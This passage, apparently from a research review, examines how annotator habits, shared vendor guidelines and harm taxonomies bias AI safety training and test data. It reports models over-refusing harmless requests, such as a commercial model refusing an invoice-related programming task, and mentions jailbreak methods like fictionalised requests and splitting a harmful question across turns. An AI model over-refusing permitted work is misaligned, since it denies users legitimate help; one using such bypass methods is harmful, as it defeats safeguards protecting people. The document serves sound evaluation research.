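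In CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers. In MNLI it hardly changed, which suggests that the variation in MNLI results came mostly from how hard each writer's examples were.

This is the best evidence in the paper that models learn from individual writers, but it applies only to prolific ones. Geva and colleagues did not repeat the control with the groups of occasional writers, so nobody knows how much of the 23-point fall was due to unfamiliarity. The control also doesn't separate a writer's phrasing from her choice of subject. If she wrote several questions about magnets, one in the training data might reveal part of the answer to another in the test data. Either way, the score on familiar writers overestimates how well a model will do with new ones.

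Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was different because it is far larger and its writers contributed more evenly. Both reasons are plausible. A model gains much more from learning a habit that hints at the answers to 17% of a small training set, which was the top writer's share of CommonsenseQA, than from learning one that covers 1% of 400,000 examples. With 380 writers, somebody else also probably uses the same phrases in a different way. But MNLI is also a different task, and its writers produced one sentence at a time, which leaves less room for personal style. Three data sets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

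Individual writers' shares of the published red-teaming data look closer to those in MNLI than to those in CommonsenseQA. The 50 most prolific workers in Anthropic's 2022 project wrote an average of about 1.6% of the attacks each, compared with 4.4% for the top five writers in MNLI and 14% for the top five in CommonsenseQA. However, Anthropic's data set was only a tenth the size of MNLI, and about 20 people wrote four-fifths of the conversations in its companion project, an average of 4% each. Personal habits might matter somewhat in data like these, but habits that a whole workforce picks up from the same guidelines could matter more, because no one writer has a large share.

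### Writers who tried to fool the model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, followed up Geva and colleagues' findings with a method much like red-teaming. Mechanical Turk workers read a passage and tried to write a sentence that a model would label wrongly. The three possible labels were the same as in MNLI. The project had three rounds, and each later round used a stronger model trained on data from the earlier ones. After each attempt, workers saw how confident the model was, and they could try again up to five times, or ten in later rounds. They earned a bonus if they fooled the model and other people confirmed that it was wrong.

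Nie and colleagues reserved some workers' examples for the test, to measure accuracy on writers whose work was not in the training data. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger model.

| Training data | BERT, whole test | BERT, unseen writers | RoBERTa, whole test | RoBERTa, unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier data sets only | 19.8 | 19.9 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
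| Plus round 1 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 50.5 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 49.7 |

The scores start at or below the 33% expected from guessing because the test contains only examples that fooled a model.

Nie and colleagues call the difference for unseen writers negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too heavily on writing style, which seems a little generous. Before the models trained on this project's data, the unseen writers' examples were no harder than the rest. After all three rounds, both models scored about four points lower on those examples than on the whole test. The whole test includes the unseen writers' examples, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers must be wider than four points. RoBERTa gained 20.9 points on the whole test but 16 on unseen writers, so about a quarter of the improvement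 did not carry over to new people. Some of the gap could be chance, but harder examples are unlikely to explain it, because it appeared in both models only after training.

Still, four points is far less than 23. The project had 162,865 training examples, about 30 times as many as OpenBookQA. The result fits the idea that a large data set weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

### Hate speech from a few accounts

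Content moderation offers a closer and much more extreme precedent for safeguards. In 2016 Waseem and Hovy released about 16,000 tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither, and many later hate speech detection systems were trained on them. The tweets were written by ordinary Twitter users, not paid annotators. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A random split puts tweets from all three accounts in both the training set and the test set.

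Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, measured how much the scores of two published systems depended on having tweets from the same accounts in both the training and test sets. The systems had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Arango and colleagues first corrected unrelated mistakes that had let test data influence training, and the scores fell to 73.1% and 79.6%. They then divided the tweets so that no account appeared in both sets, and the scores fell to 43.9% and 34.9%.

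The two pairs of scores are not exactly comparable, because the earlier pair comes from sorting tweets into three classes and the later pair from sorting them into hateful and not hateful. Merging two classes should, if anything, make the task easier, since a system no longer loses marks for confusing racism with sexism. The averages also understate how many hateful tweets the systems missed. With accounts shared, the systems caught between 48% and 81% of the racist and sexist tweets. With accounts separated, one caught 15.4% of hateful tweets and the other 3.5%.

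In this data set, a system could do nearly as well by recognising the author as by recognising hate speech. Arango and colleagues calculated that labelling everything from one account "sexist", everything from another "racist" and everything else "neither" would score 87%, better than either corrected system.

Style is only part of the explanation, because prolific authors also have favourite subjects. Many of the sexist tweets were about women commentating on football. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the data and gave it 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it marked 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the data lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%. They did not split the data so that the training and test tweets came from different authors. They also tested the classifier on five other collections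 of abusive language, where it scored between 53.0% and 61.7%, but those collections differ in subject and selection as well as in authors.

A wider range of writers seems to help a lot. Arango and colleagues limited each account to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another collection. With accounts still separated, the two systems now scored 78.4% and 75.8%. They also did better on a third collection, although the new training set was half the size of the old one. On hateful tweets in that collection, F1 rose from about 21% to 53% for one system and from about 22% to 62% for the other. Some of this improvement may come from the subjects of the added tweets rather than the number of people who wrote them.

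Author overlap does not always inflate scores this much. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.34% for detecting anxiety in posts by people who were not in the model's training data. Letting the same people appear in both the training and test data raised the F1 by only about 0.7 points.

The hate-speech case was so bad because almost all the posts from any one account had the same label. Safety data can have the same problem if crowdworkers write only attacks and the harmless examples come from somewhere else. A guard classifier might then learn to recognise the crowdworkers' writing style instead of the attacks. It would do very well on a test written by the same crowdworkers but could miss attacks from malicious users who write differently. Asking the crowdworkers to write harmless prompts as well would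 make their style a less useful clue.

### Judging alike and writing alike

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT seems to point the other way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an experiment in which OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models were right 69.6% of the time for new labellers and 72.4% for labellers they had trained on. Since guessing would be right half the time, the models kept seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with new labellers. The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models could hardly have done much better. Labellers whom OpenAI hired separately also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did.

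These results are good evidence that a model can learn judgements that other people share. They are not evidence about writing habits, because the labellers were ranking models' answers, mostly to prompts written by customers. A ranking records very little about the labeller beyond which answer she preferred, whereas someone who writes a prompt chooses its subject, length, wording and the trick it relies on, and each of those choices can become a habit.

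Agreement on labels doesn't measure how similar annotators' prompts are. Two annotators who agree on every label might write completely different prompts, and two who often disagree might rely on the same three ideas. Agreement also covers only the items that annotators are shown. Anthropic's crowdworkers would probably have agreed that a reply in "4chan mode" was harmful, but none of them thought to ask for one.

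Raters have personal habits of judgement. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust for differences between raters, points out that they use a 0–100 scale differently. A reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who may not resemble any of them. Habits of judgement are easier to deal with than habits of writing, because a developer can see from the scores that a rater is consistently harsh and correct for it.

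### Larger and newer models

BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Current chatbots are far larger, and nobody appears to have repeated Geva and colleagues' experiments on one.

Larger models are better at recognising writers. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tested models on passages of 20 to 50 words from novels, about the length of a short prompt. The two largest models identified the author about 6.5 times as often as guessing would, even for novels they had not trained on, and accuracy rose with model size. *GerAV* (2026) reports a similar trend for models fine-tuned to decide whether the same person wrote two German texts. Models can also learn a style quickly. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), versions of the older model GPT-2, each trained on one author, could distinguish that author's work from other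 people's after one or two passes through the training text.

A model that can recognise a writer won't necessarily use that information to answer. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) tested whether models rely on a similar but artificial clue. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA with a tag such as "Reward: 5" added to the correct answer of every training question. When the tag was moved to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without tags. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked just as well as "Reward". With no tag present, the models trained on tags still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so they often followed the tag on questions they could answer without it.

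No writer's habits are that reliable. On another set of questions, Jia and Wu compared a tag that was always on the right answer in training with one that was right half the time. The model followed the reliable tag to a wrong answer on 94.6% of questions, and the unreliable tag on 5.3%. Personal style is presumably much closer to the unreliable tag, so its influence on a capable model could be small. The harm also varied in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study that planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The models often did worse with more of these patterns, but not always.

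The most relevant evidence on current models comes from Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble the data for post-training, a later stage of training, from many separate collections, each with its own purpose and style of wording. Murray and colleagues traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to those collections. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one set of programming tasks, and Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formal English with unrequested code. Another collection includes about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject questions in that form even when the premise was true, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training without those examples, or with added examples of true inventions, reduced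 the error, which is strong evidence that the wording caused it.

Murray and colleagues found at least some comparable failures in all six commercial models they tested, such as refusing harmless requests or writing code that nobody needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because the words sounded like fraud. That model's training data are private, so this explanation is a guess. However, a dataset written by a dozen people will contain their habits.

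The large drops on OpenBookQA would probably shrink with larger models, because a model that can already answer a science question gains little from recognising who wrote it. Size should help less with refusal, because a developer's decision about which requests to refuse is a policy that a model can't fully work out from general knowledge. The model has to learn some of that policy from examples, which, as Murray and colleagues note, rarely show exactly where a behaviour should stop. A model much better at chemistry than BERT could still learn to classify a request as dangerous because it sounds like the people who wrote its training data.

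A vendor with its writers' account numbers could check this on a current guard classifier by repeating the 2019 control. It would train the classifier without one prolific writer's prompts and measure how many of them the classifier misses, then retrain with a tenth of those prompts included and measure again on the rest.

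## How shared writing guidelines shape training and test prompts

Removing one prolific writer's prompts from the training data does not remove the influence of the instructions that all the writers received. A company that commissions harmful prompts gives its writers a guide with rules and a few sample prompts, and a second team hired to write the test may well get the same guide. People imitate the samples, especially if they are unsure what the client wants. The rules make some forms of prompt less risky to submit than others. Reviewers then reject prompts that do not fit the guide or, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022, keep inviting back the workers whose writing they like. Researchers have measured the effect of the samples much better than the effects of rules and reviewers.

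### Sample questions in 14 data sets

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined whether crowdworkers imitated the examples in their instructions when they wrote questions for 14 data sets used to test language models. Most of the data sets were collections of questions and answers, and the instructions gave about eight examples for each task. For each data set, the researchers identified recurring phrases of two or more words in the examples, merged close variants and called the most common one the dominant pattern. They then searched the crowdworkers' questions for that pattern.

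On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions shared the dominant pattern, which then appeared in 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items. These figures vary widely between data sets, as these five show.

| Data set | Dominant pattern | Examples in instructions | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (durations) | "How long did", "How long was" etc. | 100% | no training set | 87.6% |
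| DROP | "How many" yards, points, years etc. | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is", "Which did" etc. | 29.4% | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| MultiRC | "What is", "What did" etc. | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |

Some of these patterns are weak evidence of imitation. The MultiRC instructions had only seven examples, so 14.3% is a single example, and many English questions begin with "what is". "What is the name" is harder to explain without imitation. Parmar and colleagues also point out that data sets testing similar skills have different dominant patterns, which match each data set's own instructions.

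They tested the cause directly by asking ten graduate students to write five questions for each of two tasks, either with or without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the questions about durations followed the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% without. The "what is the name" pattern fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. For durations, the students used four different patterns when they had examples and ten when they did not.

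The experiment is tiny, and Parmar and colleagues do not report whether the same students answered both versions. But both patterns became much rarer when the instructions changed and the task stayed the same. The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much imitation contributes. More than a third of the duration questions used "how long" even when nobody had suggested it, because that is the obvious way to ask.

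### Scores on questions without the pattern

Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the data sets and compared their scores on test items with and without the dominant pattern. The smaller ("base") versions of the T5 model had an average F1 of 56.4 on items with the pattern and 52.4 on items without it, a drop of 7.1%. The large versions scored 2.6% lower on items without it. For another model, BART, the gap was about 10% at both sizes, so a larger model didn't always narrow it.

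Items without the pattern could be harder, so the researchers also trained the models only on items with the pattern to find out what they had learned. The base models' average dropped to 42.2 on the other items, compared with 55.9 on pattern items. Putting the other items back into the training data raised the score on those items by about ten points, but raised the score on pattern items by only half a point. This also made the training sets larger, but if size were the reason, both scores should have risen.

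The clearest result is on DROP, where a model specialised in numerical reasoning was trained only on questions with the pattern. It scored 75.7 on questions of that kind and 31.8 on the rest. After training on both kinds, it scored 76 and 78.9, so the questions without the pattern were no harder for it once it had seen others like them.

Training only on questions that follow the pattern is the closer parallel to a correlated blind spot, because the model is never trained on other kinds of question. If the test had been written from the same instructions and also contained only the pattern, the base models would have scored 55.9, and their score of 42.2 on other questions would have gone unmeasured.

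### New writers with an old guide

Mor Geva led the 2019 study of whether models learn individual writers' habits and later co-wrote Parmar's paper, which traces much of the problem to the people who wrote the instructions. Both explanations can be right, because writers who share a guide still have habits of their own. A researcher can detect those individual habits by leaving one writer out of the training data, but this method can't detect a habit that everyone picked up from the guide, because the remaining writers have it too. *Adversarial NLI* found a drop of about four points on unseen writers, who had worked on the same project as everyone else. The drop might have been larger for people who had never read that project's instructions.

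If a developer hires new writers to create a safeguard's test but gives them the guide used for the training prompts, the test can have the same weakness as the training data. If the guide's samples are all short, direct questions, both teams will probably write mostly short, direct questions. Using different writers keeps the first team's individual habits out of the test, but the test still reflects the habits of whoever wrote the guide.

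Nobody appears to have repeated Parmar's study with refusal-training data. The opening words of a question are also a much shallower feature than the kind of harm or trick it involves. The study's largest model had 770 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have. A guide's influence on wording may matter less for current safeguards than its influence on which tricks people try.

### What vendors put in their guides

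Data vendors keep their safety guidelines private, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from documents that became public in 2025. That April, Business Insider reported on leaked instructions for freelancers who write harmful prompts for Scale AI. They included a 46-page training document, a prompt cheat sheet, guidelines on tone, a guide to fictionalisation and a safety rubric. Fictionalisation presumably means presenting a harmful request as part of a story, which is a common way to get past a refusal.

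Shared writing guidelines could narrow the range of prompts people write. Writers can copy from a cheat sheet, a guide to one family of tricks may draw attention away from others, and a rubric shows which prompts will get good marks. Scale AI describes what it sells as "evaluation and alignment data", so one company can supply both the test and the training examples. Whether it gives the same guidelines to the people who write each is not public.

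More is known about a guide from its competitor Surge AI. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes 83 pages of "Updated Safety Guidance" that anyone with the link could read on Google Docs. The guide covers what chatbots may say about medicine, sex, violence, hate speech and other subjects. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and only for internal research, although it was last updated in July 2024. Inc. names Google and OpenAI as Surge's clients and Futurism adds Anthropic, but neither links the guide to a particular client's model.

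Some of its rules depend on how the user words a request. A chatbot should refuse someone who asks how to break into an office building, but it may give a general answer to someone who asks how people do it. The distinction is reasonable, since the second person may just be curious. But a writer who needs a clearly unsafe example will probably write "how do I". If most writers do this, a guard classifier could learn to rely on those words. It would do well on a test that other people wrote under the same rule, but it might miss a burglar who asked how people break in.

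Other instructions settle questions on which workers might have disagreed. Surge warned workers that they might be misreading the rules or overthinking if they were marking answers as unsafe that they personally thought were fine. Inc. quotes no similar advice for a worker who thinks a permitted answer is dangerous. Workers were to put claims that AI will take over the world under "Unrelated to Safety". If some workers disagreed but followed the rule, their labels would not show their disagreement.

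### The case for a common guide

Developers have good reasons to want everyone to apply the same rules. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered according to personal feeling, another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

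The group with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the group using personal feeling and 73% for the group given a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines, 0.20 with personal feeling and 0.15 with the short definition. Since the short definition did not raise agreement, the detail in the guidelines seems to have raised it.

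A developer with a policy on what to refuse needs this sort of agreement. Without it, training labels contradict one another, and a failed test may only mean that the testers used a different standard for what to refuse. Outsiders can also object to rules that are written down, as Röttger and colleagues note. For example, a researcher interviewed by Inc. could criticise Surge's rule about AI takeover only because it was in writing.

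However, Röttger's annotators labelled posts that the researchers had chosen and didn't have to come up with any themselves. The experiment supports shared guidelines for labelling, while Parmar's study shows how examples affect writing. A developer could aim for both consistent labels and varied writing by giving every annotator the same detailed labelling rules and each writer different instructions.

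Röttger and colleagues point out that even for labelling, no guide covers every case, and that annotators use their own judgement where it has gaps. *STAR*, the Google DeepMind project that gave red-teamers detailed instructions, reports only moderate agreement among its annotators (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Some of them had read the same rule differently, disagreeing, for instance, about whether a story containing harmful stereotypes broke a rule against promoting them.

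### Instructions that change with every conversation

*STAR* varied its instructions by using software to fill in a template with random values for each conversation. The instructions could specify the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the type of use to imitate (such as looking up information) and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. The red-teamer chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

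Because the values were random, the researchers could later compare failure rates across them without collecting more data. Two projects that used the same template could also compare their results more fairly, which is hard when each red team chooses for itself what to test. The researchers warn that specialists may find such instructions constraining, and suggest that specialists could treat them as starting points.

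The method gave the team control over what people wrote about, and attacks were spread fairly evenly across most demographic groups. It is less clear whether the method widened coverage overall. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from *STAR*, Anthropic's 2022 project, the DEF CON exercise and a set that real users had flagged for undesirable behaviour, and grouped them into 20 clusters by theme. The three largest clusters for each project contain 56% of *STAR*'s conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. By this crude measure, *STAR*'s conversations were at least as concentrated as Anthropic's and DEF CON's. The researchers conclude only that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than structured ones.

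About 44% of the conversations that users flagged fall into two clusters, advice and recommendations, and image analysis and software. Those clusters contain only 1.3% of *STAR*'s conversations and less than 1% of each of the others. This shows that three projects with different workers and different instructions can all neglect the same large areas of use. It doesn't measure missed harm, because users may flag an answer for being useless, and *STAR*'s red-teamers couldn't upload files.

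### Changing only the instructions

*STAR*'s comparison used existing data sets, so the people, models and dates differed along with the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only the instructions, but their attackers were language models. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers and wrote nine versions of each set, each naming one of three types of harm at one of three levels of detail. One attacking model produced 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions and tried them on five target models, a total of 22,500 attempts.

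Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Including definitions of harm was associated with a lower success rate, 15.1% compared with 18.7% without them. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. The main results held when a stronger model carried out the attacks.

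The result for types of harm is better supported than the result for examples. Feffer and colleagues chose which harm to name in each version, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so another difference among those five could explain the gap. Human red-teamers might also respond differently.

Attacks can succeed more often without being more varied. Parmar's students wrote a narrower range of questions when they had examples. If examples both raise red-teamers' success rate and narrow the range of their attacks, a team given examples would find more failures but of fewer kinds, and a developer who chose instructions by success rate would keep the examples.

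Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of some type is evidence about the testers' instructions as well as the model. They want developers to publish the instructions, or at least describe them if the full text could be misused. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some reports include the instructions in full and others don't describe them. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a test's writers worked from the same instructions as the people who wrote the training data.

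If examples were dropped altogether, new workers might not understand the job. As a compromise, Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples from the work already collected and showing each writer a different random selection. Writers would still imitate what they saw, but they would not all imitate the same few examples. The pool would still lack any kind of request that nobody had yet written.

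## What a shared list of harms leaves out

Before anyone picks sample prompts for a writing guide, someone has to decide which harms the prompts should cover. Developers usually start from a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories with definitions, and order a certain number of prompts for each category, such as weapons or self-harm. Writers write prompts for a category, annotators label by category, and the developer reads the test results by category. If a harm isn't on the list, the developer pays nobody to write prompts about it, and the test results don't show that it's missing.

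The guard classifier in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) is typical. Its creators used harm categories to balance the training data, which has 3,742 examples about self-harm and 404 about politics. They list 14 training categories, and 13 of these have a counterpart among the 17 categories in their test set. Such a test is good at measuring how well the guard learned the harms its creators chose to cover.

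### Three ways for a harm to go missing

Some harms have no category. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance on the chatbot or mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI created test sets for both when it updated GPT-5 that month. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the share of responses that met the company's standards before and after the update, and estimates how many users each problem affects.

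| Kind of conversation | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Weekly users showing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 0.15% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 0.07% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 0.15% |

The earlier model did much worse in the two areas that the standard tests had left out, and one of them, emotional reliance, was apparently about as common as suicidal planning. The three scores come from different sets of conversations, all chosen to be difficult, so 27% and 77% are not strictly comparable. The new areas don't seem to have been harder to learn, since the updated model scores above 90% on all three. But OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the 97% score doesn't cover anything those taxonomies omit. Clinicians from a single network also wrote the ideal responses and rated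 the models' responses, and OpenAI doesn't say how many did both.

Other harms have a category that defines them too narrowly. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, has a category for specialised advice, including medical advice. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that annotators should accept any such advice that comes with a disclaimer, whether or not it appears to be true. A chatbot could recommend the wrong dose of a drug and pass if it also told the user to consult a doctor. The rule presumably exists because checking doses would require a medically trained annotator. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice.

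A well-defined category can also contain only the most obvious examples. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a researcher who had used BeaverTails, a public data set with 14 harm categories. It lists more than 100 harmful actions, but the researcher found that most were rewordings of the same one. Another interviewee had the same complaint about AdvBench.

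Depending on the gap, the developer may have to add a category, rewrite a definition, or find writers who look past the obvious examples. A missing category is the easiest gap to notice, because comparing two lists will often reveal it. A narrow or repetitive category is harder to notice, because it can still have a thousand prompts and an excellent score.

Longer lists should make categories less repetitive. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Astroware AI, 2026) describes a guard built by dividing 46 written policies into 2,940 subcategories and generating prompts for each one. Earlier open guards had roughly 9 to 14 categories. The smaller version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven outside benchmarks, ahead of guards more than 30 times its size. Its creators also made many other changes, such as pairing every harmful subcategory with harmless prompts on the same subject, so it isn't clear how much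 the long list contributed. Even a list of 2,940 subcategories will omit any harm that nobody thought of.

A guard may block a harmful request that fits no category on its list, but record it under the wrong harm. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several taxonomies and tested whether models could tell that an unsafe prompt belonged to none of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign such prompts to one of the remaining categories. If a guard did this, the developer's records would not show that the list was incomplete.

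### The MLCommons list and Llama Guard

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (April 2024) presented an early version of the benchmark, with a taxonomy of 13 hazards. Three months later, Meta released Llama Guard 3, an open guard classifier. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists 14 categories, 13 from the MLCommons list and one that Meta added for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs. The later Llama Guard 4 also follows the MLCommons taxonomy, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

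Meta evaluated Llama Guard 3 on an internal test set built for the same list, the MLCommons taxonomy. The model scored an F1 of 0.939 on English responses, compared with 0.877 for its predecessor and 0.805 for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task and received the taxonomy only in its instructions. Meta acknowledges that any guard model should do better on a test whose policy matches its own.

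MLCommons has since revised its list. AILuminate v1.0 has 12 hazards, and suppliers had to deliver equal numbers of prompts for each. Its definitions differ from Meta's in places, but many are nearly identical. For instance, both lists include the same five types of indiscriminate weapon, with the same examples.

| Subject | Unsafe for Llama Guard 3 | Unacceptable for AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
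| Elections | Factually incorrect information about voting | Advice about voting without a disclaimer |
| Medicine, law and finance | Specialised advice | Specialised advice without a disclaimer |
| Sexual content | Erotica | Pornography or erotic chat with the user |
| Sex-related crimes | Includes prostitution | Omits prostitution, adds revenge porn and bestiality |
| Code interpreter abuse | Has its own category | No category |

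AILuminate and Llama Guard differ enough on elections that the same answer can pass one and fail the other. A chatbot that gives the right voting date without a disclaimer breaks AILuminate's rule but not Llama Guard's, while one that gives the wrong date with a disclaimer breaks only Llama Guard's. A developer who trained on one list and tested on the other would record disagreements about policy as failures.

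Harms missing from both lists are a bigger concern for correlated blind spots. Neither list has a category for emotional reliance, and both cover content that demeans people but not milder bias, such as steering girls and boys towards different careers. Ghosh and colleagues name bias as a hazard that version 1.0 of AILuminate does not test, and describe early work on an addition that compares responses to pairs of prompts differing only in gender. Biased career advice would therefore be outside the scope of both a guard trained on Meta's list and a test built from AILuminate's. Finding out whether Llama Guard 3 actually misses such advice would require testing it with prompts from outside the two lists.

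Llama Guard 3 uses a shared list of harms, but it also reuses older data. Its English training data began with prompts from Anthropic's 2022 collection. Meta had its own Llama models answer those prompts, and collected more human and synthetic data for new categories. The categories date from 2024, but some of the examples in them come from crowdworkers who had never seen the list.

Listing a category also doesn't mean that a guard has learned it well. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* directs developers to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 for code interpreter abuse, because Meta did not optimise the 1-billion-parameter version for it.

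### How researchers decide what counts as harm

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming data sets. They began with the creators of popular public data sets, so the sample is heavily academic. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The interviewees' habits may differ from those of data vendors, but other people download, cite and build on these data sets.

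Twelve interviewees had created their own data and ten had reused somebody else's. Some reused a data set because little else existed when they started. Others chose one because earlier papers had used it, which let them compare results fairly. They usually accepted its definition of harm too, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that they rarely questioned it afterwards. Those who created their own data mostly took their categories from established taxonomies, so they also relied on other people's definitions.

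Some definitions of harm came from software. One interviewee collected real conversations, used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts, and kept only those whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful. That method builds Llama Guard's blind spots into the data. If Llama Guard misclassifies a harmful response as safe, the prompt is left out, so testing Llama Guard on the data later cannot reveal the mistake. The same interviewee considered the data representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy.

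Personal judgement also affected what researchers included. One researcher chose mostly requests for illegal advice and few for fake news about celebrities, which they considered less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. A third, working on prompts about stigma, asked people for suggestions and reviewed papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

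Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that these practices neglect the context of a request, the type of interaction and the particular user. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single messages. But a chatbot that refuses a direct question about building a bomb may answer it in pieces over a longer conversation. The paper cites a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns. The interviewees also tended to assess harm to people in general, without considering children or older adults. One researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

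A list of topics leaves all of this out. A team could fill every category with single messages from an imaginary average adult, and its results table would look complete. The interviews can't show how much harm goes undetected as a result, because they cover how people made their choices, not how safeguards performed. The paper recommends building scenarios around particular communities and writing harm categories with experts in the relevant field. It also gives a large role to researchers in human-computer interaction, the authors' own discipline, but OpenAI's experience with emotional reliance lends the advice some support.

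One interviewee avoided a fixed list by collecting real users' conversations with a chatbot and then sorting them into six types of risk. This method can find harms that nobody expected, but the types depend on who does the sorting.

### Training without a topic

A missing category matters less if a safeguard can generalise from the other categories to recognise harmful requests in the missing one. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of language models, reports that a model's best category score on its safety-alignment tests was on average 16.8 points above its worst. It suggests that models may learn the harms in their training data and generalise poorly to others, and *Poly-Guard* (2025) suggests something similar for guards. But some categories may be harder than others, and comparing scores across categories can't separate the two explanations.

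Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested this more directly in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They built a small, 86-million-parameter guard that classifies prompts and highlights the words that make them unsafe. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a data set that sorts unsafe prompts by risk topic. Then they chose four topics at random, removed every training example about them, retrained the guard, and compared the two versions on the same test prompts. The table gives F1 scores for unsafe prompts.

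| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Performance barely changed on three of the topics. On copyright, the F1 score dropped by 25 points to 62.2%, and the guard also became worse at highlighting the unsafe words. Islam and Surdeanu describe this score as an accuracy and call it reasonable for a topic the guard had not been trained on. But an F1 score may overstate how many unsafe prompts the guard catches. The description of the data implies that all the test prompts for a topic are unsafe. If so, false alarms are impossible, and the share of prompts the guard catches is F1 / (2 − F1). By that formula, it caught 77% of the copyright prompts with full training and 45% without.

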